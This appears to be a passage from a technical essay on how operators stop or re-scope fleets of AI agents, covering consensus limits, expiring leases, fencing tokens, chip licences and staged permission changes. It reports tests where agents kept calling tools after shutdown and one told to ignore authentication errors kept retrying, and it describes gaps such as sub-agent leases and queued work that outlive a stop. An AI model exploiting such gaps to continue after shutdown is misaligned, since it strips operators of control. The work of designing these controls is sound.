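When no agents crash, stopping simultaneously takes the fleet an extra 0.9 seconds. The fleet gains little from this if its clocks are 50 milliseconds apart, because forwarding the order already gets the agents to stop within 50 milliseconds of each other. The extra rounds are more useful if the clocks agree to within 1 millisecond, or if the agents' work is itself divided into rounds.

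None of these guarantees covers the faulty agents. An agent whose machine has crashed has stopped, but van der Meyden also describes crashes that disable only an agent's transmitter. In both cases, the other agents stop receiving messages from it. An agent without a transmitter can still make payments if it has another way to reach the bank, so the operator may need an enforcement point to stop it.

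### Dropped messages and the cost of deciding when to stop

Moses and Tuttle extend the analysis to faulty agents that keep running but fail to send or receive some messages. How hard it is to work out when common knowledge has arisen depends on which messages can go missing.

| What faulty agents may fail to do | Computation needed to stop as early as possible |
|---|---|
| Send | Efficient |
| Receive | Trivial |
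| Send or receive | NP-hard |
| Send or receive, but the intended receiver can tell which side failed | Efficient |

When a message is missing, agents cannot tell from that alone whether its sender or its receiver is faulty. A set of faulty agents can explain all the missing messages only if it includes the sender or the receiver of each one. Finding the smallest such set is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP.

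Under the formal definition, agents can have common knowledge but be unable to work out in time that they have it. The hardness result applies only to protocols that always stop as early as possible. A protocol that always waits as long as its worst case requires doesn't need to calculate whether the agents have common knowledge.

### Stopping early with shorter messages

Complete histories grow exponentially as agents send them back and forth, so practical protocols have to exchange less information. Van der Meyden shows that deciding as soon as common knowledge arises is still a good rule with this limited exchange, provided the agents don't tell one another which value they chose. Under that condition, no other protocol that exchanges the same information decides at least as early in every run and earlier in some.

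If messages also reveal nothing about the agents' actions, and failures cannot corrupt the agents' records of what they have done, no protocol with the same exchange decides earlier in any run. Without these stronger conditions, another protocol might decide earlier. For example, under the rule, an agent decides as soon as it discovers that it has been dropping messages. If it carried on as normal instead, its later messages might help the others decide sooner.

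Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange*, apply this approach to crashes. They assume synchronised clocks, a known limit on message delays and a choice between two values. Their results show how much each extra piece of information helps:

- FloodSet agents can't decide before round t + 1 or round n − 1, whichever is earlier, where n is the number of agents.
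- Counting missing messages helps only an agent that hears from nobody else.
- Recording which agent held which preference helps more. If t is 10 and four agents crash before sending anything, the others can decide in round 8 instead of round 11.

They also introduce SendWaste, a protocol in which agents send an estimate of the waste instead of a list of crashed agents. An agent counts the messages missing in the current round and subtracts the round number. It keeps the highest estimate it has calculated or received, and decides in round t + 1 minus that estimate. SendWaste is at most one round slower than Dwork and Moses's protocol, but its messages don't get longer as t grows.

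SendWaste can decide one round later than Dwork and Moses's protocol. Suppose t is 10 and four agents crash in round 1, each failing to reach just one agent, a different one each time. Dwork and Moses's protocol combines the four reports, so D is 3 and the agents decide in round 8. Under SendWaste, no agent misses more than one message in round 1, so all estimates stay at zero. In round 2, every remaining agent misses four messages and the estimate rises to 2, so the agents decide in round 9.

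### Agents that lie

An agent that sends false messages causes more trouble than one that falls silent. Suppose C passes the operator's instruction on to A and B, which then tell each other what C said. C tells A to stop, but B reports that C told it to continue. Either B is misreporting C's message, or C gave A and B different instructions. If B is lying, A must follow C and stop. A cannot tell whether B or C is lying, so it also stops if the liar is C. But in that case B, by the same reasoning, follows the instruction C gave it and continues.

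In 1980, Pease, Shostak and Lamport published the general result that n agents can guarantee agreement despite t liars if and only if n is at least 3t + 1 (recounted in Anand and Pappas, *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, 2026). The result assumes that agents know who sent each message but can't prove to others what they received. The limit does not apply to signed messages, because if C had to sign its instructions, A and B could compare them and see that C had sent both.

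A fleet of 10,000 agents can reach agreement without signatures if at most 3,333 of them lie. Tolerating t liars takes at least t + 1 rounds in the worst case, which for 3,333 liars is more than five minutes. If some agents cannot communicate directly, the network must also stay connected after the removal of any 2t agents. A fleet whose messages all pass through the controller fails this condition even for one liar, since removing the controller cuts off every agent.

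### Agreement without a limit on delays

The round counts depend on a known limit on message delays. Without one, even a single possible crash can prevent agreement. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, make these assumptions about a group of two or more agents:

- Every message to a working agent arrives correctly and exactly once, but may take arbitrarily long.
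- Agents can run at any speed, have no synchronised clocks, and cannot tell a crashed agent from a slow one.
- Agents are deterministic, and at most one crashes.

The theorem applies to any protocol that can reach either decision but never lets two agents decide differently. Every such protocol has some run within these assumptions that goes on forever without any agent deciding.

The proof has three steps:

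1. *Some starting state leaves the outcome open.* Line up the starting states so that each differs from the next in one agent's preference. If every state fixed the outcome, two neighbours would have opposite outcomes. But if the agent whose preference differs crashed at the start, the others could not tell the two states apart.
2. *An open state can always lead to another open state, whichever message must arrive next.* Other messages may have to arrive before it. If no order of arrival kept the outcome open, the outcome would at some point depend on the next step of a single agent. If that agent crashed, the others would have to decide without it, even though the outcome still depended on it.
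3. *The agents can remain undecided forever.* Each agent in turn receives its oldest message, in a way that keeps the outcome open.

The proof constructs a run in which no agent crashes and every message arrives. The agents fail to decide only because they must allow for a crash.

Fischer and colleagues stress that their theorem does not make agreement impossible in practice. A system can have limits on its delays, or its designers can settle for reaching a decision with probability 1. The example fleet has a 50-millisecond limit, so the theorem does not apply to it.

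The theorem is about agreement on *whether* to stop, and doesn't require the agents to stop at the same time. Agreement and simultaneous stopping are separate problems, as the table shows for deterministic agents.

| Conditions | Agree whether to stop | Stop simultaneously on an order |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on delays, no crashes | Possible | Impossible |
| No limit on delays, one possible crash | No guarantee of a decision | Impossible |
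| Synchronous rounds, up to t crashes | By round min(f + 2, t + 1) | In round t + 1 − D |
| Synchronous rounds, up to t liars, no signatures | Possible if n > 3t | Possible if n > 3t |

In the first row, agents can agree by waiting for everyone's preference and applying the same rule, but they can't know when the others have finished waiting.

The theorem also doesn't rule out an order that eventually stops every agent that doesn't crash. If agents forward the order before stopping, then once one of these agents has it, they all eventually stop, however long the messages take. They never have to agree to continue, so there is no choice between stopping and continuing that could stay unresolved.

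### Experiments with language-model agents

These theorems show when a suitable protocol exists, but not whether language-model agents will find one if a prompt only tells them to agree. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents built on two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Each agent started with a number from 0 to 50. In every round, it proposed a number to all the others, gave a reason and voted on whether to finish. The agents succeeded if two thirds voted to finish within 50 rounds and all held the same number, which had to be one of the starting numbers.

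In 600 runs without faulty agents, the agents succeeded 41.6% of the time. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16. Most failed runs ran out of time. With the larger model, mentioning in the prompt that some agents might be malicious cut success from 75.4% to 59.1%. An ordinary program would succeed every time in one round by having each agent send its number to the others and then adopt the smallest.

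Anand and Pappas ran a similar test with 15 honest agents built on Llama-3.2-3B and a varying number of faulty ones. In theory, the honest agents can agree with up to seven faulty agents present. In one set of trials, they agreed in one of ten runs with two faulty agents and in three of ten with four. With six faulty agents, they failed in all ten runs whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

When a classical filter discarded the highest and lowest proposals before the model saw them, the honest agents agreed in all or nearly all runs. Even with no faulty agents, the filter raised success from 60% to 100%. However, the faulty agents followed a single strategy that the filter handles well, so its success against other strategies is uncertain.

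Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, found that language-model agents solving school mathematics problems maintained consensus with up to six malicious agents out of seven, far beyond the classical limit of one third. This does not contradict the theorem, because each agent can work out the answer to a mathematics problem by itself. The theorem applies to agents that depend on one another's messages to learn what to decide, as when only some of them have heard from the operator.

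The Qwen and Llama models in these tests are small and far weaker than today's leading ones, so the success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The tests still show how prompted agents can depart from the assumptions behind the guarantees. Under the theorems, any agent that departs from the protocol is faulty, even if it means well. A group with no malicious members can therefore exceed its limit of t faulty agents.

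The agents also had no fixed protocol. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) shows that agents need common knowledge of one another's strategies to solve the consensus problem. Agents that improvise their strategies from a prompt may lack this common knowledge. They also choose their words partly at random, whereas the classical protocols fix each agent's next step.

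An operator can avoid these problems by running the agreement protocol in ordinary code outside the model. For a stop order, the operator can often avoid the need for agreement by signing the order, because each agent's host machine can then check it independently.

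## Permissions that expire unless renewed

An agent that runs until it receives a stop order will keep running if the order is lost, even if the order was signed. An operator can reverse that default with a lease, a permission to run that expires at a stated time unless the operator renews it. A lost message may then stop an agent too early, but it won't keep the agent running after the lease expires.

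### From shared files to agents

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea for workstations that share files. A workstation that keeps its own copy of a file can read it quickly, but the copy is out of date as soon as somebody changes the original. The file server therefore grants the workstation a lease of, say, 10 seconds, during which nobody can change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation crashes or loses its connection, the server waits for the lease to run out before allowing any change.

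Some files, such as system programs, are on every workstation. For these, the server regularly sends all workstations a lease extension. To replace such a file, the server leaves it out of the next extension and waits for the leases to expire, without having to contact any workstation.

An operator can stop a fleet in the same way. In the example fleet, leases could work as follows:

1. The controller sends each agent a signed lease with an expiry time, which is 30 seconds after the time of issue on the controller's clock.
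2. About every 10 seconds, it sends a renewal, which is a new lease with a later expiry time.
3. Before each action, the agent compares its own clock with the latest expiry time it has received. It starts the action only if the lease is still valid.
4. Once the lease has expired, the agent starts nothing more until a valid renewal arrives.

To stop the fleet, the controller sends no more renewals. To stop a single agent, it leaves out that agent's renewals.

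### When the last action ends

Let t be the time on the controller's clock when it stops issuing leases, L the length of a lease, d the largest difference between any two clocks, and a the length of the longest action.

- No lease expires later than t + L on the controller's clock.
- An agent's clock may be d behind, so the agent may treat its lease as valid until t + L + d.
- An action that starts just before then ends at most a later.

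Every action therefore ends by

t + L + d + a.

With 30-second leases, the example fleet stops within 30 + 0.05 + 5 = 35.05 seconds. The formula has no term for message delays, and it holds even if the network loses every message after t.

A stop order that arrives stops an agent sooner than an expiring lease does, so an operator can use both. One round of orders stops about 9,900 agents within 5.05 seconds, and the leases of the other 100 expire within 35.05 seconds.

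Agents can shorten the wait by being more cautious. If they treat each lease as ending 50 milliseconds early, d drops out of the formula. If they also start only actions that are sure to end before the lease does, a drops out too, and the fleet stops within 30 seconds.

Gray and Cheriton point out that a slow clock is more dangerous than a fast one. A holder whose clock runs fast gives up its lease early, which is safe, but one whose clock is a minute slow keeps its lease for an extra minute. Ordinary drift is harmless, because it adds up to less than a millisecond in 30 seconds. Corrections are a bigger danger, because if software sets an agent's clock back by a minute, the agent keeps its lease a minute too long.

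Agents that start sub-agents can also weaken the bound. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal controls for agents, cites the observation that an operator may have to stop each sub-agent separately. Leases can avoid this, but only if no sub-agent's lease outlasts its parent's. Otherwise a parent could grant a 30-second lease just before its own expired, and each further generation would add another 30 seconds.

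### Counting from the moment of receipt

The bound depends on the lease including its expiry time. Suppose the controller instead sends "run for another 30 seconds", and the agent starts counting when the message arrives. If delivery takes at most 50 milliseconds, this adds only 50 milliseconds to the bound, but if delivery can take any length of time, there is no bound.

In a critique of the Redlock locking algorithm, Kleppmann (2016) recalls an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds. If a renewal sent just before t were delayed that long, the agent would stop when its earlier lease ran out, restart 90 seconds after t and run for another 30 seconds. Its last action could end 125 seconds after t. If the renewal had stated an expiry time, it would have expired before it arrived.

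Gray and Cheriton note that a lease can be stated as a duration if clock drift has a known limit. One safe method is for the agent to request each lease and count the duration from when it sent the request. The controller cannot have granted the lease before then, so a 30-second lease ends for the agent no later than the controller expects, apart from drift.

### Why a lapse stops agents separately

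Suppose the controller stops after sending a round of renewals over the network that loses 1% of messages. About 9,900 agents receive the last renewal and can run for another 30 seconds. About 99 agents missed it but received the one before, so they have 20 seconds left. On average, one agent missed both and has 10 seconds left.

An agent whose lease lapses cannot tell whether the controller has stopped sending renewals or the network has lost them. If the network has lost them, the agent stops while the rest of the fleet keeps running. Leases therefore ensure that each agent stops by a deadline, but not that the whole fleet stops together.

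Like the built-in rule to stop at 17:00, expiring permissions stop all agents at the same moment only if the agents share a perfect clock and nobody can extend the expiry time.

The agents learn nothing about one another, but the controller can infer from elapsed time that all 10,000 have stopped. If the agents obey their leases and the clocks stay within their limits, the controller knows this 35.05 seconds after t without receiving any reports. Gray and Cheriton considered this kind of reasoning useful well beyond file caches.

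### Agents stopped by mistake

With a renewal every 10 seconds, the controller sends each agent 8,640 renewals a day. Suppose an agent stops after three losses in a row, and the network loses each renewal independently with a probability of 1%. The chance that a given renewal is the third loss in a row is one in a million. Across 10,000 agents, this gives

10,000 × 8,640 × 0.01³ ≈ 86

wrongly stopped agents a day.

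The figure of 86 wrong stops a day assumes that the third renewal arrives before the lease expires. If the controller issues a lease at time 0 and sends renewals at exactly 10, 20 and 30 seconds, the third arrives just too late. Losing the first two is then enough to interrupt an agent, which would happen about 8,600 times a day. Sending a renewal every 9.9 seconds fixes this and raises the number of wrong stops only to 87 a day.

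*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) accounts for the same problem in the opposite direction. Under this specification, agents send a server regular messages, called heartbeats, to show they are still working. The server marks an agent as unreachable after 2.5 intervals without a message, which leaves room for one lost heartbeat and some variation in delivery times.

The operator can choose how long the lease lasts and how often to renew it. The table assumes 1% independent loss and a little slack.

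| Lease | Renewal every | Last action ends within | Agents stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 15.05 seconds | About 17,000 a day |
| 10 seconds | 2 seconds | 15.05 seconds | One every 23 days |
| 30 seconds | 10 seconds | 35.05 seconds | 86 a day |
| 30 seconds | 5 seconds | 35.05 seconds | One every 16 years |
| 60 seconds | 10 seconds | 65.05 seconds | One every 32 years |

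Longer leases and more frequent renewals both reduce mistakes, but only longer leases delay the stop. Frequent renewals also use little bandwidth. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, describes a similar system whose heartbeats are 168 bytes each, so sending one to every agent in the fleet every 2 seconds would take 840 kilobytes a second.

Even 86 mistaken lapses a day may not matter for agents that work alone. If a stopped agent resumes when the next renewal arrives, it loses about 10 seconds, so the fleet loses less than 15 minutes of agent time a day in total. A mistaken lapse is more serious for the payment agents. The debiting agent would lapse by mistake about once every four months, and the crediting agent would make about 240 unmatched credits during the pause.

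An agent is most vulnerable to missed heartbeats before its first lease arrives. Deochake simulated 100 agents over 100 heartbeats each, and an agent lost access only if it missed four in a row. When 1% of heartbeats were lost, one in 10,000 attempts to use a service failed, even though no agent missed two heartbeats in a row. The likely cause is that an agent missed its first heartbeat and so had no lease to present. Giving each agent a lease when it starts would avoid this.

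### When every lease lapses together

These figures hold only if losses are independent. If the controller crashes or its connection fails, no renewals go out and the whole fleet stops within 35.05 seconds.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a failure of this kind in October 2025. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* explains that one AWS system tracks a lease for each physical server and records the results of regular checks in the DynamoDB database. When DynamoDB failed, the leases started to time out. Recovering from the effects took much longer than fixing the original fault. According to AWS, the database's address records were back by 2:25 a.m., but customers still had trouble with the server-rental service until 1:50 p.m.

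A second, independent route for renewals reduces this risk. Deochake also suggests a grace period, which lengthens the bound by a stated amount, and a buffer of heartbeats that the parent agent prepares in advance. In the simulation, a buffer of three heartbeats cut wrong refusals at 10% loss from 0.15% to 0.01%. Deochake says these measures don't weaken safety, but agents can keep using prepared heartbeats after the parent has stopped, so a buffer effectively lengthens the lease. The operator can cancel the prepared heartbeats by changing the parent's key, but must then notify every service that checks them, and those messages can also get lost.

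Deochake calls it unacceptable for mission-critical work to freeze after 40 seconds without heartbeats, but argues that access should end by default where a rogue agent could do irreversible harm. The right length for a lease depends on whether an interruption or a rogue agent would do more damage. An agent that controls a hospital's ventilation may need a lease of an hour, while one that can send payments to strangers may need only a few seconds.

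### Work left half done

The formula allows 5 seconds for *a*, which is enough time for an agent to finish its current action but not a task with many actions. The agent that has sent two of five invitations would still leave two guests misinformed.

A lease does give some warning. In the example fleet, an agent that has missed two renewals has about 10 seconds left, which is enough time for two more actions, even if they are the longest ones. It could use them to save its progress or tell the guests that the meeting is uncertain. If a renewal arrives in the meantime, the agent can carry on with its task. With 1% loss, each agent would have a false alarm like this slightly less than once a day.

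A ten-second lease may be too short for some work. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the legal scholar Kolt's point that terminating an agent in a high-stakes setting can cause large economic losses. The operator can give such agents longer leases, or limit each task to what the agent can safely complete or undo in the time left.

### Between checking a lease and acting on it

An agent that checks its lease before every action can still act after the lease has expired. Kleppmann gives an example of this bug, which the database HBase once had. A program holding a lease on a file checks the lease, then pauses while its machine clears unused memory. Such pauses are usually short but have sometimes lasted minutes. By the time the program resumes, the lease has expired and another program has changed the file. The first program then writes its outdated version.

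Checking again just before writing doesn't solve the problem, because the pause can come between the check and the write. The network can also delay the write request after the program sends it. In the formula, *a* must include all these delays. If an agent's machine can freeze for 90 seconds in the middle of a 5-second action, *a* is 95 seconds. If there is no limit on pauses or delays, there is no deadline.

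The solution is for the resource that the agent acts on, such as a file store or a bank's payment service, to make its own check. Kleppmann recommends fencing tokens, which are numbers that increase with each new lease:

1. The first program receives a lease with the number 33 and then pauses until the lease has expired.
2. The second program receives a lease with the number 34 and writes to the file store, which records that number.
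3. The first program resumes and sends its write with the number 33. The store rejects it because it has already seen 34.

The developers of etcd, a program that manages such leases, give the same advice and demonstrate the failure and the remedy with a small example.

Fencing tokens need an extra step when the operator shuts down a fleet. The store rejects token 33 only because it has already received token 34, and after a shutdown no agent receives token 34. The operator can tell the store to accept nothing below 34, but that order can also get lost. Even so, reaching one store and waiting for its acknowledgement is easier than reaching 10,000 agents. Alternatively, each request can carry the lease's expiry time, which the store compares with its own clock. The fleet's bank would then accept no payment later than 30.05 seconds after t, however long the agent paused or the network delayed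 the request.

Deochake's system puts the check at the resource. Each parent agent produces a signed heartbeat every 10 seconds, and a sub-agent must include a recent one whenever it uses a service. The service needs only the parent's public key and a clock to check the heartbeat. A heartbeat stays valid for up to 40 seconds, and in Deochake's test the last successful use came 39.2 seconds after the parent stopped. The time limit restricts when a sub-agent can gain access, but an action it has already started can continue after the heartbeat expires.

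Deochake also ran the system with agents built on GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model. With ordinary access tokens that last an hour, five agents made 175 more tool calls in the 45 seconds after their parent stopped. With heartbeats set to expire within 20 seconds, they made 48 calls in the first 12 seconds and none afterwards. In another test, an agent was told to ignore all authentication errors. It kept trying after its access had ended, but the services checked its access themselves and refused all 10 attempts. When the only safeguards ran inside the agent's own software, it made 20 successful calls.

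### Work that has already left the agent

A service may accept a request while the lease is valid but carry it out much later. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with another provider. The controller then cancels the task, revokes its access token and detects that the agent's process has exited. Another program can still pick up the queued message and turn the reservation into a purchase.

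They tested this with an action that was already scheduled when the shutdown began. The action went ahead in both runs where the controller only cancelled the task, and in a run where the controller withdrew the authority behind it but the service ran no check of its own. It failed in both runs where the service also blocked actions under the old authority when it came to execute them. The block also held after a restart and against a process left over from before the shutdown.

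If agents can schedule work for the next morning, the longest action in the fleet lasts until the next morning, not 5 seconds. To keep the 35-second deadline, every service that stores work for later must check the lease again when it carries out the work. Even then, a lease prevents new effects but does not undo earlier ones.

### Licences built into AI chips

Some researchers want to build leases into the chips that run AI models. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a valid licence from a regulator or another authority, and the chip checks the licence without a network connection. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues that this is necessary because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

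In Petrie's design, each chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls some simple but essential operation, such as addition, and works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number, and the authority returns a signed licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can use it twice.
3. The licence adds a fixed amount to the allowance, and each operation subtracts one.
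4. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip, and the chip's calculations fail.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

This allowance limits how much a chip can compute, but not when it must stop, because an idle chip that stays switched on keeps its allowance. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier design that works through a software update. Each licence allows a number of clock cycles, for example 10¹⁵, which is about a week's use at 1.7 billion cycles a second. A further weakness of this design is that owners can save licences, so someone with ten unused ones could run a chip for almost ten weeks after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that owners have used their old licences before granting more.

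A stated expiry time would restore the deadline, provided the chip has a clock that its owner cannot set back. *Resourced Authority* (2026) applies chip licences to the governance of deployed agents, and its licences include both a computing budget and an expiry time. A slow online process decides whether to sign the next licence, while the chip enforces the current one by itself.

Chip licences also last much longer than the leases in the example fleet. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends making them valid for days, so that a network failure doesn't shut down legitimate users. A three-day licence makes a stolen chip useless fairly soon, but it expires far too late to stop agents that are breaking into other computers.

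Some designs slow the chip instead of stopping it completely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that either shut down or slow down when their licence runs out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) mentions a proposal from the research institute RAND in which chips fall to 1% of their normal performance. If the example fleet's chips slowed this much, its 10,000 agents could still do as much computing as 100 agents at full speed.

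Ansari says that hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licences still need research and have no working prototypes. Many states would also refuse to depend on chips that a foreign authority could disable. The US Chip Security Act has a narrower aim. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Congress is considering the bill for its annual defence act. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would require exported chips to have a mechanism for verifying whether someone has illegally diverted them, according to the text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). A chip could meet that requirement by reporting its location and still run indefinitely without a licence.

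## Changing agents' permissions while they run

Stop orders and expiring leases only take permissions away. Sometimes an operator wants agents to keep working under different rules, for example because their jobs have changed or one of them has made mistakes. Changing what agents may do without halting them, called re-scoping, can be harder than halting them because, for a time, some parts of the system follow the old rules and others the new ones. The mixture may allow something that neither set of rules allows.

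### A mixture of two safe rule sets

Suppose a bank has agent A approve payments and agent B execute them, so that no agent can complete a payment alone. An approval service and a payment service each keep a list of the agents they accept. The operator now wants A and B to swap roles.

| Stage | Approval service accepts | Payment service accepts | Agent that can do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | A | B | None |
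| Approval service switches first | B | B | B |
| Payment service switches first | A | A | A |
| New rules | B | A | None |

Whichever service switches first, one agent can both approve and execute payments until the other service switches. If the controller sends both orders at once over the lossless network, this lasts at most 40 milliseconds, long enough for one payment at 25 a second. If a network loses one of the orders, the agent can do both until somebody notices.

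Even a perfectly simultaneous change would not be enough, because A could approve a payment just before the change and execute it just after. Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues (2012), in *Abstractions for Network Update*, describe this problem for packets crossing a computer network while its rules change. In their example, an entry switch sends traffic to three filters, and only the first blocks remote logins from untrusted users. The operator wants the second filter to take over some of the untrusted traffic. If the second filter changes first, it blocks trusted users, and if the entry switch changes first, untrusted logins get through. A safe order exists, but it has four steps, including waiting for packets already in transit. If the first and third filters swap roles, no order of adding the new rules piece by piece is safe.

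### Narrowing and replacement

A pure narrowing, in which the new rules allow only part of what the old ones did, avoids this problem. During the change, each service applies either the old list or a shorter one, so no service allows anything that the old rules prohibited. The controller can send the orders in any sequence, and the only danger is that some agents keep a permission for too long. This assumes that the rules only list permitted actions. A rule such as "B may pay if A may not" could give B a new power when A loses one.

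Halting an agent is the extreme case of narrowing its permissions, because it removes all of them. It can still leave work half done, as with the unmatched credits, but it can't give the agent new permissions.

The swap is a replacement, since it removes some permissions and adds others. An operator can split any replacement into a narrowing followed by a widening. But the widening is safe only once the narrowing has taken effect everywhere, and the controller must detect when that has happened.

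### What agents can decide without hearing everything

The CALM theorem separates questions that machines can answer from partial information from those they cannot. The name stands for "consistency as logical monotonicity". Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, call a program P monotonic if extra input never makes it withdraw an output. Formally, for any sets of inputs S and T,

if S ⊆ T, then P(S) ⊆ P(T).

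The theorem states that a program has a consistent distributed implementation without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. "Consistent" means the outcome doesn't depend on the order or timing of messages. "Coordination" means messages that the machines must exchange even if one of them already holds all the data, because that machine must check that the others have nothing to add. Tom Ameloot and colleagues published the standard proof, and *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (2025) gives a more general one.

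Hellerstein and Alvaro illustrate the difference with two tasks in which machines exchange parts of a graph:

- *Finding deadlocks.* Transactions in a database are deadlocked if they wait for one another in a circle. A machine that has seen the whole circle can report it at once, because learning about further waiting transactions won't break the circle.
- *Deleting unused objects.* A program can delete an object from memory if no chain of references leads to it. A machine that sees no such chain must ask all the others first, because one of them may hold the missing link.

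Stop and revocation orders are like deadlocks in that once an agent learns of one, no later message can make it wrong to act on it. Suppose each agent keeps a list of every order it has received and shares the list with other agents, which add any entries they lack. The orders can arrive in any sequence, and an agent that finds its own name on the list can stop immediately. If every order eventually reaches every agent, all the lists end up the same, although the theorem sets no limit on how long this takes.

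Checking that a permission has *not* been revoked is like deleting an object. If the payment service finds no revocation on its list, there may be none, or one may still be on its way. The service therefore needs a freshness guarantee, an assurance that its information was complete at some recent time. It can get one by checking with the controller before every payment, or by accepting only permissions that the controller has recently renewed. With renewal, the service may keep accepting a revoked permission until its lease expires. Checking before every payment removes most of that delay, but a service that loses contact with the controller must then refuse all payments or risk honouring a revoked permission.

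An operator can restore a revoked permission by leaving the revocation in place and issuing a new permission with a new number. The operator should not delete the revocation, because the deletion could reach one service before the original revocation and another service after it, and the two could then end up with different lists. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe how Amazon's shopping cart avoided a similar problem by keeping one growing set of added items and another of deleted items. Each service can safely drop a revocation from its list once the revoked permission would have expired anyway.

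Checkout was harder for Amazon, because a server that had not yet received some of the changes would charge for the wrong items. In a later design, the checkout message lists all the changes that came before it, and the server waits until it has them. If the operator numbers its revocations, a payment request can also require the service to process numbers 1 to 212 first. This determines which revocations apply to that payment, but the operator may already have sent number 213.

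### Version numbers

Reitblatt and colleagues solve the mixed-rule problem by attaching the rules to the work instead of to a moment in time. Their two-phase update would swap the payment roles as follows:

1. The controller installs the new rules at both services alongside the old ones. Each service applies the old rules to payments marked "version 1" and the new rules to those marked "version 2".
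2. When both services have confirmed, the controller tells the system that creates payments to mark new ones "version 2".
3. When the last version 1 payment has finished, the services delete the old rules.

For a while, A approves version 1 payments and executes version 2 payments, but never does both for the same payment. Reitblatt and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that if the old and new rules both guarantee some property of each packet's path, the property also holds throughout the update.

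The new rules apply to new payments within 150 milliseconds, and work never pauses. If either service fails to confirm, the controller does not go on to step 2, so the old rules stay in force everywhere. That is acceptable for a planned change but not if an attacker controls A.

*Enhanced Algorithms for Consistent Network Updates* (Sukapuram and Barua, 2023) points out that the method doesn't specify how to detect when the last old packet has left the network. To detect when its last version 1 payment has finished, a bank could count the unfinished ones or give each one an expiry time.

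The method also protects only rules about single payments. If the bank forbids an agent from approving one payment and executing another on the same day, A breaks that rule during the change. A service would have to check each agent's past actions to prevent this. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Bounded Agents that keeps such a history and rejects prohibited combinations. Its guarantee holds only if the system decides on actions one at a time, because two services deciding at once could each allow one of the two actions in a forbidden combination.

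In an emergency, the operator can raise the lowest permission version the services accept, which cancels all older permissions at once, much as fencing tokens shut out old lease holders. In *Sovereign Execution Broker*, He and Yu (2026) built an enforcement point that works this way. Agents hold no credentials for changing a company's cloud systems. Instead, they submit a certificate to a broker, which makes the change only if the certificate's policy version and revocation number match the current ones.

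The broker fetched the current numbers every 5 seconds. After He and Yu raised the revocation number, the broker took 2.6 seconds on average, and at most 5.2, to start rejecting all the old certificates. When they simulated failures of the revocation service, the broker refused every request once its stored numbers were 5 seconds old.

Fetching the number for every request would remove most of this delay and add little time. A fetch took 2.4 milliseconds, while the broker's checks and other steps already added 28 milliseconds to a typical change in Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. But any failure of the revocation service would then block all work immediately. Raising the number also cancels every outstanding certificate, so agents that have done nothing wrong must apply again.

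### A stage that allows only what both rule sets allow

An operator can also move agents from the old rules to the new ones through a safe intermediate set. This set allows only actions that both the old and new rules allow, so the first change only removes permissions and the second only adds them.

In the swap, the two sets have nothing in common, so the intermediate stage allows neither approvals nor payments:

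1. The controller tells both services to accept nobody and to cancel approvals for payments that nobody has executed. Otherwise A could later execute a payment it had approved.
2. Each service lets the actions under way finish and then confirms. This takes up to 5.1 seconds, including both messages.
3. The controller sends the new lists, which arrive within another 50 milliseconds.

The swap takes up to 5.15 seconds, so at 25 payments a second, up to almost 130 payments have to wait. Less work stops when the old and new rules overlap more. For example, if the only change is to the payment limit, from 1,000 euros to 1,000 in another currency, the agents can still do everything else.

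If one service does not confirm, the controller cannot safely send the new list to the other service. If each entry on the lists is a 30-second lease, the controller has to wait at most 35.05 seconds after it stops renewing the leases.

### Joint consensus

Raft, a protocol that keeps identical records on several servers, has an intermediate stage that doesn't interrupt work. An operator might run a fleet's controller on three Raft servers, so that the fleet still has a controller if one server crashes. The servers elect a leader, and a majority of them must agree on each decision, including the election.

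Suppose the operator expands the group from three servers to five, and each server switches to the new membership list on its own. Servers 1 and 2 may still use the old list, on which two of three is a majority, and elect server 1. Servers 3, 4 and 5 may already use the new list, on which three of five is a majority, and elect server 5. The fleet then has two leaders, which could send it conflicting orders.

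Raft prevents this with a transitional stage called joint consensus:

1. The leader sends out a transitional configuration, which each server uses as soon as it arrives. A decision under it needs a majority of the old three servers and also a majority of the new five.
2. When majorities of both groups have stored it, the leader sends out the new configuration.
3. When a majority of the new five have stored the new configuration, the change is complete, and any servers that are no longer members can shut down.

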